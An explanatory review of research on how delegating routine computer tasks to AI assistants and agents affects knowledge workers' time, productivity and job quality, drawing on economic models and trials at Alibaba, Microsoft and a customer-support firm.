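# Effects of delegating routine computer work to AI on knowledge workers' productivity and job quality

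## Routine computer work and the ways automating it could change a job

Knowledge workers, whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, spend part of every week on computer tasks that support their main work. Solicitors file correspondence, doctors write up consultations, and accountants copy figures from invoices into ledgers. Since about 2023, AI systems built on large language models (programs that learn to write by training on vast amounts of text) have been able to do some of this work, and many employers have bought them for that purpose. Researchers have tried to measure the effects on workers, mainly on their productivity, the quality of their jobs, and the tasks that make up those jobs.

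Accounts of how automating routine computer work changes a job vary a good deal. One reason is that "saving time" and "being more productive" sound similar but mean different things. Another is that theories of what makes a job satisfying or well paid disagree about what happens when its easiest parts are automated.

### Routine computer work, assistants and agents

Routine computer work is the recurring screen work that supports a job's main purpose, such as email, meeting notes, data entry, filing and scheduling. For some people, such as secretaries, it is close to the whole job. O*NET, the US government's occupational database, lists drafting correspondence, scheduling appointments and organising files as typical duties under *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants, Except Legal, Medical, and Executive*. *Secretaries & Administrative Assistants*, on its sister site for job seekers,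 My Next Move, adds entering information into databases, and the entry for *Executive Secretaries and Executive Administrative Assistants* adds travel arrangements, invoices and replies to routine inquiries. Engineers and managers do many of the same things between other tasks.

Economists use "routine" more narrowly, to mean tasks that follow explicit rules a programmer can write into software (Autor and Thompson, 2026, *Beyond Job Displacement*). Payroll sums are routine in this sense, and ordinary software took them over long ago. Explaining to suppliers why a payment is late is a weekly task, but nobody could write down the rules for it. Autor and Thompson see the ability to learn from examples, without explicit rules, as what separates modern AI from earlier machines. That ability is also why email and meeting notes are now candidates for automation.

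Delegation means giving a task, or one step of it, to an AI system and then checking or using the result. An AI assistant drafts, summarises or searches when a worker asks. An AI agent carries out several steps by itself while a person supervises or checks afterwards. For example, an office worker answering a meeting request with an assistant asks for a draft reply, corrects the date and sends it. An agent reads the request, compares two calendars, books a room, sends the reply and files the thread, and at the end of the day the worker reviews a list of what it did.

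Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, put this difference into an economic model. They call a step "augmented" when AI does it and a person checks the output, and "automated" when AI does it and the output goes unchecked to the next AI step. In their example, a data scientist has AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, but reads only the report, so fetching and analysis are automated and drafting is augmented. The key factor in the model is where a person checks the work, and using an agent moves that check to the end.

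### Time saved, productivity and job quality

Time saved is the difference between how long a task took with AI and how long it would have taken without it. Researchers cannot observe the second time for the same piece of work, so they estimate it. They may compare workers who have the tool with a control group of similar workers who do not, or compare the same workers before and after they get it. They may also ask workers how much time they saved, which is quick but relies on their memory. Researchers measure task times with a stopwatch, software logs or workers' own estimates.

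Measuring only time can mislead, as Lijo (2026) shows in *Counting the Bandages* with two imaginary analysts. Both use AI to write a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Lijo, an independent researcher, argues that the second analyst has shifted twenty-eight minutes of work to whoever eventually finds the two wrong figures. He would compare two whole ways of working, each up to the point where someone uses the result, and report the change in undetected errors beside the change in time.

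Productivity is output of a given quality per hour worked. When work comes in countable units, such as invoices or customer messages, researchers count them, and they can have graders judge quality without knowing which workers had access to AI. Much office work has no such unit, and saving time on it does not always increase output. For example, a manager who saves an hour on meeting notes may spend it in an unproductive meeting.

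Job quality is how good a job is for the person doing it, including satisfaction, strain, autonomy, meaning, hours and pay. Pay and paid hours appear in company or government records, but the rest mostly has to come from questionnaires. The records miss a lot, including substantial changes to a job that leave pay the same. The economist Joshua Gans describes such a change in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), where a software engineer uses AI for documentation and support tickets and spends the freed hours refining a tool they enjoy working on.

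### The job as a bundle

Most thinking about how automation changes jobs starts from the idea that "every job is a bundle of tasks", as Autor and Thompson put it. A plumber, for example, fixes pipes, diagnoses faults, estimates costs, orders parts and makes appointments. AI usually takes over some tasks in a job and leaves others, and the effect on the worker depends partly on how hard those tasks are to separate.

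Some tasks are easier to separate from a job than others. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson give the example of travel expenses. No profession specialises in handling other people's expenses, and the task is hard to hand over completely because only the traveller knows why each cost arose. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026), Garicano, Li and Wu build a model around the cost of separating tasks, because labour markets price jobs rather than tasks. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) explains that, as a result, AI can take one task out of a weak bundle and leave a narrower job, while a strong bundle can stay whole even when AI helps with part of it.

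Employers can also change which tasks make up a job. In an example from Gans, AI begins to read the images that a hospital's radiologist used to read. The hospital might have the radiologist supervise the AI as well as talk to other doctors, or it might hire a specialist to supervise it. Demirer and colleagues found that theory could not determine whether jobs would become broader or more specialized. AI reduces the skill needed for the tasks it takes over, which makes it cheaper both to staff broad jobs and to split work between people. A trial that lasts a few months and holds job descriptions fixed will not measure these changes.

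### The arithmetic of saved time

Within a fixed job, a simple sum gives the time saved:

hours saved = (hours spent on the task × share of the task AI can do × proportional cut in time) − hours spent instructing and checking

A hypothetical administrator works forty hours a week and spends ten of them on email. An AI assistant can help with the five hours she spends on standard replies, and it cuts that time by 60 per cent, or three hours. Telling the assistant what to write and reading its drafts takes one hour, so she saves two hours, which is 20 per cent of her email time and 5 per cent of her week. National surveys also tend to find savings of a few per cent of working hours.

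The 60 per cent is a cut in time. A tool that lets someone write 60 per cent more messages an hour cuts the time per message by only 37.5 per cent, which would save the administrator a little under one hour, about 2 per cent of her week.

The last term of the sum, the time spent instructing and checking, matters most when each piece of work is small. Suppose her five hours of standard replies are 120 messages, at two and a half minutes each. The assistant takes a minute and a half off each one, but instructing and checking add thirty seconds. If they added ninety seconds, she would save nothing. By the same reasoning, Lijo derives a ceiling on the speed-up, equal to the time by hand divided by the time spent instructing, waiting and checking. For these replies the ceiling is five times, however good the AI becomes, unless the checking also gets shorter. He borrows the idea from Amdahl's law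 in computing, under which the part of a job that a tool cannot speed up limits the speed-up of the whole.

Some drafts also fall short. *GDPval* (2025), which compares AI systems with professionals on realistic work tasks, accounts for this by adding the AI's working time, an expert's review time and the time people need to fix inadequate work. Demirer and colleagues divide the time for one round of instructing and checking by the probability that the AI succeeds, since the worker repeats the round until it does. If one draft in two is usable, the administrator's one hour of instructing and checking averages two hours, and her saving falls from two hours to one.

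AI agents can save time by completing several steps before a person checks the work. For example, processing an invoice might take three steps (reading it, entering the figures and matching them to an order), where AI succeeds at each step 95% of the time and each check takes three minutes. With a check after every step, the formula of Demirer and colleagues gives an expected time of about nine and a half minutes. If a person checks only the end, the chance that all three steps worked is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Dividing three minutes by that gives an expected time of about three and a half minutes. But if AI succeeded at each step only half the time, a single check at the end would take longer than separate checks, with expected times of 24 and 18 minutes. Small gains in reliability can therefore have little effect until they make it worthwhile to delegate all the steps together.

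This calculation assumes that the person checking the end of a long chain notices every failure and takes no longer than they would to check a single step. Both assumptions are optimistic for office records, where a wrong figure can look exactly like a right one. Lijo asks how serious each missed error would have to be to cancel the time saved. The administrator saves one minute per reply, so if one extra reply in every hundred goes out with a mistake that takes someone a hundred minutes to fix, the mistakes cancel the saving.

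Workers are tempted to check the tool's output less because doing so makes them look faster. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes the tool errs ten times less often than it really does seems about twelve minutes faster per task, if a present error takes five minutes to find on average. Once repairs are counted, the same worker takes up 33.5 more minutes of the organisation's time. These results are deduced from a model of ideal checking, without data on people, but they give a reason to distrust any time saving reported without a measure of errors.

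### Where the saved time can go

The administrator's two hours have to go somewhere, and each destination leaves a different trace.

| Use of the two hours | What a study would record |
|---|---|
| More output | More messages or invoices handled in the same paid hours |
| Better output | The same number, with fewer corrections or higher marks from graders |
| Other tasks | Less time on email and more on something else, which may have no countable output |
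| Rest at work | The same hours and output, longer gaps in the software logs, perhaps less strain |
| Shorter hours | The same output in a shorter working week |

If she spends the two saved hours on more of the same work, her output per hour rises by 5.3 per cent, because she now does in thirty-eight hours what used to take forty. Her output per hour rises by the same amount if she goes home two hours early, although her employer gets no extra work. If she rests during those hours but still records forty on her timesheet, her measured productivity does not change.

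Gans offers a theory for the second row. Drawing on his work with the economist Avi Goldfarb, he argues that when the quality of a service depends on several essential activities, time saved on one can go into doing the others more carefully. He calls this the focus mechanism, and his example is a manager who spends less time on scheduling and prepares better for a difficult negotiation. Gans notes that deadlines, promotion hopes and pressure from managers can instead turn the saved time into a faster pace or a longer day, which researchers call work intensification. Some people also work longer because they like the tasks that remain. A record of hours worked shows the longer day but not which of these caused it.

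### What the rest of the job becomes

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, everyone would do the other 10 per cent. Gans asks when the remaining work grows into a better job and when it just means less work for fewer people. Psychologists and economists give rather different answers.

The hopeful one is that less drudgery leaves more meaningful work. It usually rests on job characteristics theory, which two organisational psychologists set out in the 1970s. Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, hold that people find their own motivation when they learn that they personally have done well at something they care about. Five features of a job bring this about. Skill variety is the range of abilities it calls for, task identity means doing a whole piece of work from beginning to end,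 and task significance is its effect on other people. Autonomy is freedom over when and how to do the work, and feedback is clear information, from the work itself, about how well it went. They combine the five into one score:

motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Because the score multiplies, a job with almost no autonomy scores very low however varied it is. The theory therefore gives less reason for optimism about AI than people sometimes think. Suppose the administrator's job scores 3, 4 and 5 on the first three features and 4 on each of the others, on scales from one to seven. Her total is 64. AI then takes over the standard replies, and her variety rises from 3 to 5. But she now works through a queue of drafts in an order set by the software, and her autonomy falls from 4 to 3. Her total drops to 56, so by this measure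 her job is worse even though the drudgery is gone.

This theory predicts more satisfaction and meaning where freed time goes to varied work that people control, and little gain or a loss where they mostly approve drafts. The effect should be larger among people who want to grow in their work, a trait Hackman and Oldham measure separately. It should also show up in questionnaires before it shows up in performance. In their test on 658 employees, the score had a correlation of 0.43 with general satisfaction and only 0.24 with managers' ratings of how well people worked. The 0.43 may be inflated, since the same employees described both their jobs and their feelings about them.

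In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson examine how automation affects pay and who can get a job. They define an expert task as one that needs specialised knowledge or training, and assume that a worker must be able to do every task in the job that has not been automated. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining ones are harder on average and fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If it removes the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

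Their main example is a pair of clerical jobs that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. For accounting clerks, software took over basic bookkeeping and left the problem-solving. The number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real wage rose from $13.07 an hour to $18.17. For stock and inventory clerks, software took over the record-keeping and price calculations that had needed training, and left counting and shelving. The number of these clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their average wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because more productive clerks met all the demand.

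Email and data entry can be expert or inexpert work, depending on the job. In professional jobs, Autor and Thompson class data entry, filing and standard reports as inexpert supporting tasks, so delegating them should make the job more demanding. In basic clerical jobs, such tasks were often the most expert part. If a lawyer and a legal secretary gave the same letters to the same AI system, the theory predicts that their pay would move in opposite directions. To test this, a researcher would need years of wage and employment data, job advertisements that show whether entry requirements have changed, and a record of which tasks were delegated. A trial of a few months could at most show whether people spend more of their time on the difficult parts of their jobs.

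Elsbach and Hargadon (2006), in *Enhancing Creativity Through "Mindless" Work*, see value in easy work itself, which neither of these accounts does. They define mindless work as work that is low in both difficulty and performance pressure, such as photocopying, sorting papers and restocking supplies. Hard tasks tire a person's capacity to direct attention. An easy task lets it recover while the person is visibly doing something useful, which is why Elsbach and Hargadon prefer it to free time. They cite a study in which a software firm introduced quiet hours for its engineers. The engineers liked the idea, but they went back to interrupting each other when deadlines pressed, and the quiet hours broke down.

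Elsbach and Hargadon acknowledge limits to their proposal. It concerns creative jobs under constant heavy workload, it is a framework rather than a test, and the suggested dose (half an hour or more, several times a week) comes from anecdotes in the business press. Much routine computer work also falls outside their definition. Writing an email to an unhappy client, for example, involves pressure. Filing and copying figures between forms fit better, though even these stop being restful when a mistake would have serious consequences. Checking AI output seems to fit worst because it is dull but needs steady attention, like the factory jobs they expressly exclude, where a daydreaming machinist could lose a finger.

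If Elsbach and Hargadon are right, overloaded professionals who delegate easy tasks and fill the time with harder work should be more tired or have fewer good ideas, even if they say they are glad to be rid of the chores. A study testing this would need to do more than ask them how creative they feel, because Elsbach and Hargadon report that professionals under time pressure think they are more creative while measures of their work show that they are less creative.

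All of these accounts concern existing tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, also consider tasks that technology creates. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. New tasks that people do better than machines return work to people, which they call the reinstatement effect. In their reading of US industry data, displacement sped up and reinstatement weakened over the three decades before they wrote, which slowed employment growth.

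The arithmetic above counts the hour that the administrator spends instructing and checking her assistant against the time she saves. In this theory, that hour is also a new task, and whether it is a good one depends on the expertise it requires. *What makes new work different from more work?*, an MIT Stone Center summary of research by Autor and three colleagues, holds that new work pays a premium because it requires expertise that few people yet have. Checking drafts for wrong dates may not require such expertise, but setting up and correcting the agents that a whole department relies on might. A study would have to record which tasks are new since the tool arrived, how many hours they take, and whether employers pay more for them or create new job titles around them. A survey that asks only how much less time people spend on email will miss these tasks.

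## Experiments on writing tasks and customer messages

Short experiments can measure fairly directly how much time AI saves, because researchers can give many people the same kind of task and let a randomly chosen half use AI. Some used writing tasks done for the experiment. Others took place at companies that handle customer messages, where software records the time of every reply.

### Writing with ChatGPT in early 2023

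For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) recruited 453 college-educated professionals online about two months after ChatGPT came out. The participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each did two writing tasks of twenty to thirty minutes, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second task. The control group signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the writing from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and participants earned more for better grades.

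On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the group offered ChatGPT took 17. After adjusting for time spent on the first task, Noy and Zhang estimated a saving of 11 minutes, or about 40 per cent. A 40 per cent cut in time would let someone complete two-thirds more of these tasks in an hour. Average grades were 4.5 in the ChatGPT group and 3.8 in the control group. These figures measure the effect of being offered ChatGPT. The effect of using it was larger, because only about 80 per cent of the people offered it used it, and so did 10 to 20 per cent of the control group.

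Weaker writers gained most from ChatGPT. The correlation between grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 in the control group but only 0.14 among people with ChatGPT. Those who had started with low grades gained one or two points, while those who had started with high grades kept them and just finished sooner.

The gap narrowed because most people submitted roughly what ChatGPT had written. A third said they had not edited it at all, and most of the others spent two minutes or less editing. Those who edited for longer did not get better grades, and ChatGPT users scored no higher on average than ChatGPT's unedited text. The experiment largely compared GPT-3.5's writing with the participants' own.

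Noy and Zhang's experiment was a favourable test of ChatGPT because a short prompt could describe each task completely, and the tasks needed neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company. People therefore needed almost no time to instruct the AI or check its output. Noy and Zhang expect smaller savings in real jobs, where people have to check facts, and their follow-up surveys support this. Two weeks later, people who used ChatGPT at work rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.4 during the experiment. About a third of those who did not use it said that it was no use in their job, mostly because it did not know enough about their customers or products. Much office email has the same problem, since a reply to a supplier about a late payment, for example, depends on what happened last month.

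Two months after the experiment, 42 per cent of the people who had been given ChatGPT had used it at work in the previous week, compared with 27 per cent of the control group.

Participants also enjoyed the task more with ChatGPT, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The difference had disappeared two weeks later, and Noy and Zhang think it reflected people's first encounter with a new technology. The finding provides little evidence about job quality, which needs to be studied in trials that follow people through whole working weeks.

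### Going back to work without AI

Because AI helps with only some tasks, people who use it keep switching between working with it and working alone. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and three colleagues studied that switch in experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. According to Braun's *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (2025), some participants used ChatGPT for a first task, such as an email, a Facebook post or a performance review, and then did a second task without it, while others did both tasks unaided.

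The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, reprinted from the researchers' article in *Harvard Business Review*, describes four studies with more than 3,500 participants. AI improved people's work on the first task. For example, performance reviews were longer and more analytical, and emails were warmer. But when people moved on to a second task without AI, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by 11 per cent on average and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. People who did both tasks without AI felt much the same on each. The article gives only averages across the four studies, not each study's result or number of participants, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

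The researchers also asked people how much in control of the work they felt. People felt less in control while using AI and regained that feeling when they later worked alone, but they enjoyed working alone less. Job characteristics theory does not predict this, since it treats control over one's work as a source of motivation. The researchers' explanation is that AI had removed the most demanding and interesting part of the first task, so working alone afterwards felt dull by contrast.

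If that is right, the effect should depend on what people delegate. Writing a performance review requires thinking about a particular person and what would help them. Copying figures between forms doesn't, so a worker who hands it over may lose nothing worth having. The researchers tested writing and brainstorming, so their results do not show what happens when people delegate routine work. The way people share a task with AI may matter too. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compared different ways of dividing creative writing between people and AI. Several saved time, but giving people a passive role in the early creative stage could lower both their satisfaction and the quality of the work.

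Wu and colleagues' results do not contradict Noy and Zhang's, because Noy and Zhang asked how people felt about the task they had done with ChatGPT, while Wu and colleagues asked about the next task. Wu and colleagues also warn that lower motivation could lead to burnout over time, but their experiments were too short to test this.

### Suggested replies in customer support

Customer support lets researchers study real work in which each conversation has a countable result. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the rollout ran from November 2020 to February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released. During each chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to internal documents about technical problems.

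The study used a staggered rollout, not a randomised trial. Researchers compared how results changed over the same period for workers who had the tool and workers who did not have it yet. The comparison is fair if both groups would have changed in the same way without the tool. If managers had given the tool first to teams that were already improving, for example, the estimate would be too high.

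Workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average, which is equivalent to spending 13 per cent less time on each. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and the quality of their work improved, while the most experienced and most skilled became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. In an earlier draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at 14 per cent and the gain for novices at 34 per cent. They also found signs that workers learned from the assistant and that it improved their English.

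Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in the 2023 version that workers with the assistant were also more likely to stay with the company. Staff turnover is useful evidence about job quality because it comes from records rather than questionnaires, but it is indirect. Novices may have stayed because the work became more pleasant, or because they were now good enough at it to keep their jobs.

### Alibaba's randomised trial of an AI assistant

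Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested a similar assistant in a randomised trial in January and February 2024. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed the results for 5,940 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform. All had less than a year's experience, and 2,895 got the assistant for four weeks. The workers handled refunds, exchanges, delivery fees and similar matters by text, usually with two or three chats open at a time. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Workers could send the suggestion with one click, edit it first, or ignore it.

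On an average day, workers with the assistant used its suggestions in 29 per cent of their chats. About 18 per cent of these workers never used it and 6 per cent used it in every chat. Ni and colleagues therefore estimated both the effect of being offered the tool and the effect of using it in all chats rather than none.

| Outcome | Effect of being offered the assistant | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
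| Time to identify the problem | 7.9% shorter | 27.6% shorter |
| Length of the whole chat | 1.1% shorter | 4.1% shorter |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.04 higher | 0.18 higher |
| Customer returns with the same problem within three days | No clear change | No clear change |

The second set of effects is about four times as large as the first because offering the assistant raised the share of chats handled with it by only about 25 percentage points.

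The effect on the whole chat is small because identifying the problem takes about 36 seconds of a chat that lasts nearly eight minutes. Even if AI did this instantly, the chat would be only 8 per cent shorter. Lijo derived the same kind of limit for checking time. Most of a chat is spent waiting for the customer, consulting other systems and carrying out the solution, none of which the assistant did.

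Customers gave higher ratings but came back just as often. Ni and colleagues suggest this was because the assistant could help workers reply faster but could not let them offer anything new, since the company's rules on refunds and exchanges stayed the same. Workers with the assistant sent more messages for each one they received, and their customers wrote shorter messages and sent fewer photographs.

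The gap between stronger and weaker workers narrowed, as in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, but at Alibaba the best workers did clearly worse. Ni and colleagues divided workers into five groups by their customer ratings before the trial. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest group and lowered them by 0.28 points in the highest, where slightly more customers also came back with the same problem. The gain in the lowest group looks too large to take literally, because the same estimates imply that a worker in that group who used the assistant in every chat would go from an average rating of 2.2 to 4.3, higher than the top group's rating before the trial.

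The decline among the best workers seems to come from how they divided their attention. With the assistant, they spent about 27 per cent more time away from each chat, dealing with other customers, and took 9 per cent longer to reply. Customers were also more likely to come back within ten minutes, which suggests that something had been left unfinished. Yet these workers handled no more chats than similar workers without the assistant. Ni and colleagues found little support for other explanations, including harder cases, worse suggestions and too much trust in the AI. However, the evidence for the extra time away is statistically weak, and they describe their explanation as consistent with the data but not proven.

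Alibaba surveyed workers five months later, when everyone had the assistant. Of the 93 respondents with the highest performance rank, 67 per cent agreed that it made their work easier, as did 66 per cent of the 191 with the lowest ranks. The groups differed more on motivation, with 61 per cent of the highest-ranked and 71 per cent of the lowest-ranked agreeing that it made them more motivated. This is weak evidence about job quality because the survey had no comparison group and the employer ran it, although answers were anonymous. Some respondents were also probably not in the trial, since 19 per cent said they had worked there for more than two years, which no trial participant could have done by then.

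### Supervising an AI agent at Alibaba

Later in 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent on the same platform. Unlike the earlier assistant, which drafted messages for workers to send, the agent talked to customers itself while a worker supervised. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed this trial of 647 workers and 680,676 chats in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. For the first two weeks of August, everyone worked as usual. For the rest of the month, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent, while the other 345 continued to handle every chat themselves.

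The agent could take only chats about standard problems that it could solve by following the company's written procedures, which made up 5.8 per cent of chats. More than half of the ones it took were about payments. The agent worked out the problem from the customer's order and chat history, asked questions, and proposed a solution. Alibaba sorted both groups of workers' chats by whether the agent could take them, so Wang and colleagues could compare the same kind of chat across the groups.

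A worker could watch the conversation on a separate screen and take over at any time. Because workers could not watch everything, two programs also monitored each chat. One checked for requests beyond what the agent could handle, and the other for signs that the customer was frustrated. When either found a problem, it passed the chat to the worker. Wang and colleagues call these handoffs technical and emotional escalations, respectively. After any takeover, the worker finished the chat alone.

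Workers cannot check an agent like this just once at the end, as in the model of Demirer and colleagues, because by then the customer has already read all the messages. The worker has to supervise the agent during the conversation, usually while answering other people.

#### Speed, ratings and repeat contacts

Across all chats, the average length fell by 3.2 per cent in the group with the agent, with no clear change in customer ratings or in the number of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days. Chats the agent could take were about 15 per cent shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on the five-point scale. Chats it could not take were 1.8 per cent shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points.

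Most of the time saved came from chats that people handled from start to finish, because the agent could take so few. Weighted by the number of chats, those handled by people contributed about 1.7 percentage points to the overall reduction, and those the agent took contributed about 0.9.

Wang and colleagues then compared each chat the agent took with a similar chat that a worker in the control group had handled alone. They matched chats on the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message, the worker's past performance and other factors. They estimated chat length on a logarithmic scale and reported the coefficients as percentages, which is inaccurate for large changes. The table gives exact conversions, so the published 64.6 per cent fall in length for chats that the agent finished alone becomes 48 per cent.

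| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customer rating | Customers who came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |
| Technical escalation | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 percentage points more |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 percentage points fewer (weak evidence) |

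So a person had to take over in about two-thirds of these chats, and those chats took longer than if a person had handled them from the start. All the time saved came from the remaining third. In those chats, customers were no more likely to come back, which suggests that the agent solved their problems about as often as a person would have. But they gave much lower ratings, and Wang and colleagues think this was because of the way the agent communicated.

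The figures in this table are weaker evidence than the overall results, because Alibaba randomised workers, not escalations. A chat counts as an emotional escalation only if the customer became frustrated. The matched chats in the control group started out similarly, but only some of them would have gone badly. Part of the 0.93-point drop therefore reflects which chats ended up in that row. The apparent benefit of stepping in early has the same problem, because workers may have chosen to take over chats they could see how to fix.

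#### Less effort after emotional escalations

Wang and colleagues also found that workers who had taken over sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation and 10.0 after a technical one. A language model rated the messages, and two research assistants checked a sample of the ratings. Workers were rated as proactive, for example because they explained something or followed up without being asked, in 44 per cent of emotional escalations and 58 per cent of technical ones. In emotional escalations they also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, but showed as much empathy.

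Wang and colleagues suggest that workers tried less hard because they thought the conversation was beyond saving. They compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying after learning that their efforts make no difference. Emotional escalations tended to come late in a chat, after frustration had built up, so some of the difference may reflect that less of the conversation was left. However, the number of exchanges with the customer after the takeover was nearly the same, at 5.1 and 5.5, and timing does not obviously explain why workers were less proactive in those exchanges.

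The way Alibaba paid them may have contributed. They were remote gig workers who earned a fixed amount per chat, which Alibaba multiplied by a quality bonus only for chats that the agent could not take. In the chats that it could take, a worker who won back an angry customer therefore earned no more than one who did the minimum. This does not explain why workers tried harder after technical escalations, which paid the same. But it gave them little reason to put effort into a chat that already looked lost, and an employer that rewarded workers for winning customers back might get a different result.

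#### More attention to other customers

The trial's most encouraging result for the workers' own part of the job is the improvement in the chats that the agent could not take. Workers who had the agent switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less on other things during each one, out of an average of three and a half minutes. Wang and colleagues conclude that people could concentrate better on the customers who needed them because the agent was doing part of the work.

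This is close to what Gans calls the focus mechanism, in which time saved on one activity goes into doing another more carefully. The effects are small, but they come from comparing randomly assigned groups, so they are better supported than the findings about escalations. Pay may again have had an influence, since these were the chats that earned the quality bonus. In Alibaba's earlier trial, the opposite happened among the best workers, who used the assistant and then spent more time away from the customer they were helping.

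#### Supervision as a kind of work

The trial gives an early view of how a job changes when part of it becomes supervising an agent instead of doing the work. Out of every hundred chats, a worker still handled about ninety-four in the usual way. The agent started the other six, finished two, and handed four back. Taking over those four differed from answering a customer from the beginning, because the worker had to notice a problem or respond to an alert, read what the agent and the customer had written, and continue the conversation, sometimes with a customer who was already annoyed.

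In terms of job characteristics theory, workers lose some task identity, because they no longer handle these cases from beginning to end, and some control over when work arrives. They may gain some variety. The trial cannot show how these changes balance out, because Wang and colleagues used company records and chat transcripts, which do not include workers' own views of their satisfaction or strain.

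Supervision was also a new task in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, but Alibaba did not treat it as needing more expertise. Workers followed the same written procedures and earned the same base rate per chat. They also earned it for chats the agent finished without them, so some of the benefit of automation in this trial went to workers. An employer that paid by the hour would have kept that benefit unless it chose to share it.

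Wang and colleagues discuss whether companies should make supervision a separate job. Specialists might notice frustrated customers sooner and be more willing to help them. But Wang and colleagues think that spending all day with customers the agent had already failed could exhaust specialists emotionally, and specialists might gradually lose the skills that come from handling ordinary cases. Workers who do both jobs keep those skills and can give other customers the extra attention, but they are slower to step in when the agent fails. The trial tested only the combined job.

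The agent in this trial dates from the summer of 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. A current agent could probably take more than 6 per cent of chats and finish more than a third of them alone, so the trial's figures on speed and escalation are likely out of date, like much of the evidence on AI at work. It is less clear that supervising the agent would become easier. If better agents solve most technical problems, a larger share of the chats that reach a worker may come from customers who are already frustrated, and workers in this trial made the least effort in those chats.

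## Randomised trials of an AI assistant in office software

Most office work has no countable unit like a customer chat, so a trial that Microsoft ran in office jobs measured how people spent their time. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. For six months, about half of them had Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Outlook (email), Teams (meetings and chat), Word and Microsoft's other office programs.

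In the November 2025 revision of their paper, Dillon and colleagues report that workers who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the trial and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did.

### How the trial assigned licences

The trial ran from September 2023 to October 2024, when Copilot was new and Microsoft let each firm buy at most 300 licences. Participating firms agreed to randomly assign at least 50 of these within a pool of at least twice as many workers. Each firm chose its own pool, some from a single department and others from many parts of the company. Where firms provided job titles, most participants were early or mid-career staff such as analysts, project managers and professional service providers.

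Workers who got a licence could choose how much to use Copilot. In Outlook it summarised long email chains, flagged messages that needed a reply and drafted answers. In Teams it summarised meetings and listed follow-up tasks, and in Word it drafted text and answered questions about documents. The control group kept its existing software. Workers in either group could also use other AI tools, such as ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of adding Copilot to the tools people already had.

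Dillon and colleagues had logs of what workers did in Microsoft's programs from May 2023, at least four months before any firm handed out licences. This let them use difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each worker's week with the change among control workers at the same firm over the same months. Some people get far more email than others, and comparing each worker with their own past removes much of that noise. Random assignment would have made a simple comparison fair too, and the groups started out almost identical, at 11.6 and 11.7 hours of email a week, but the results would have been less precise.

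### How clicks become hours of email

Outlook's logs list actions, such as opening an email, with their times. Dillon and colleagues grouped these into sessions. A session starts when a worker opens an email and continues as long as they open another within 15 minutes. It ends when they leave the last email or, if it stays open on the screen, 15 minutes after they opened it.

The rule counts short gaps between emails as email time. If an administrator opens emails at 9.00, 9.10 and 9.20 and closes the last one at 9.22, the session lasts 22 minutes, even if she spent most of that time on a spreadsheet. If she had read the same emails one after another, from 9.00 to 9.06, the session would have lasted six minutes. Counting the gaps is reasonable if she is writing replies, but it overstates email time if she is doing something else.

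By this measure, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the trial. An earlier paper by the Microsoft team, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), counted only the time spent reading messages, which averaged 2.8 hours a week in the control group. It covered the 56 firms and roughly 6,000 workers the team had data for by then. Writing replies probably explains part of the difference, and other work between emails probably explains some of the rest.

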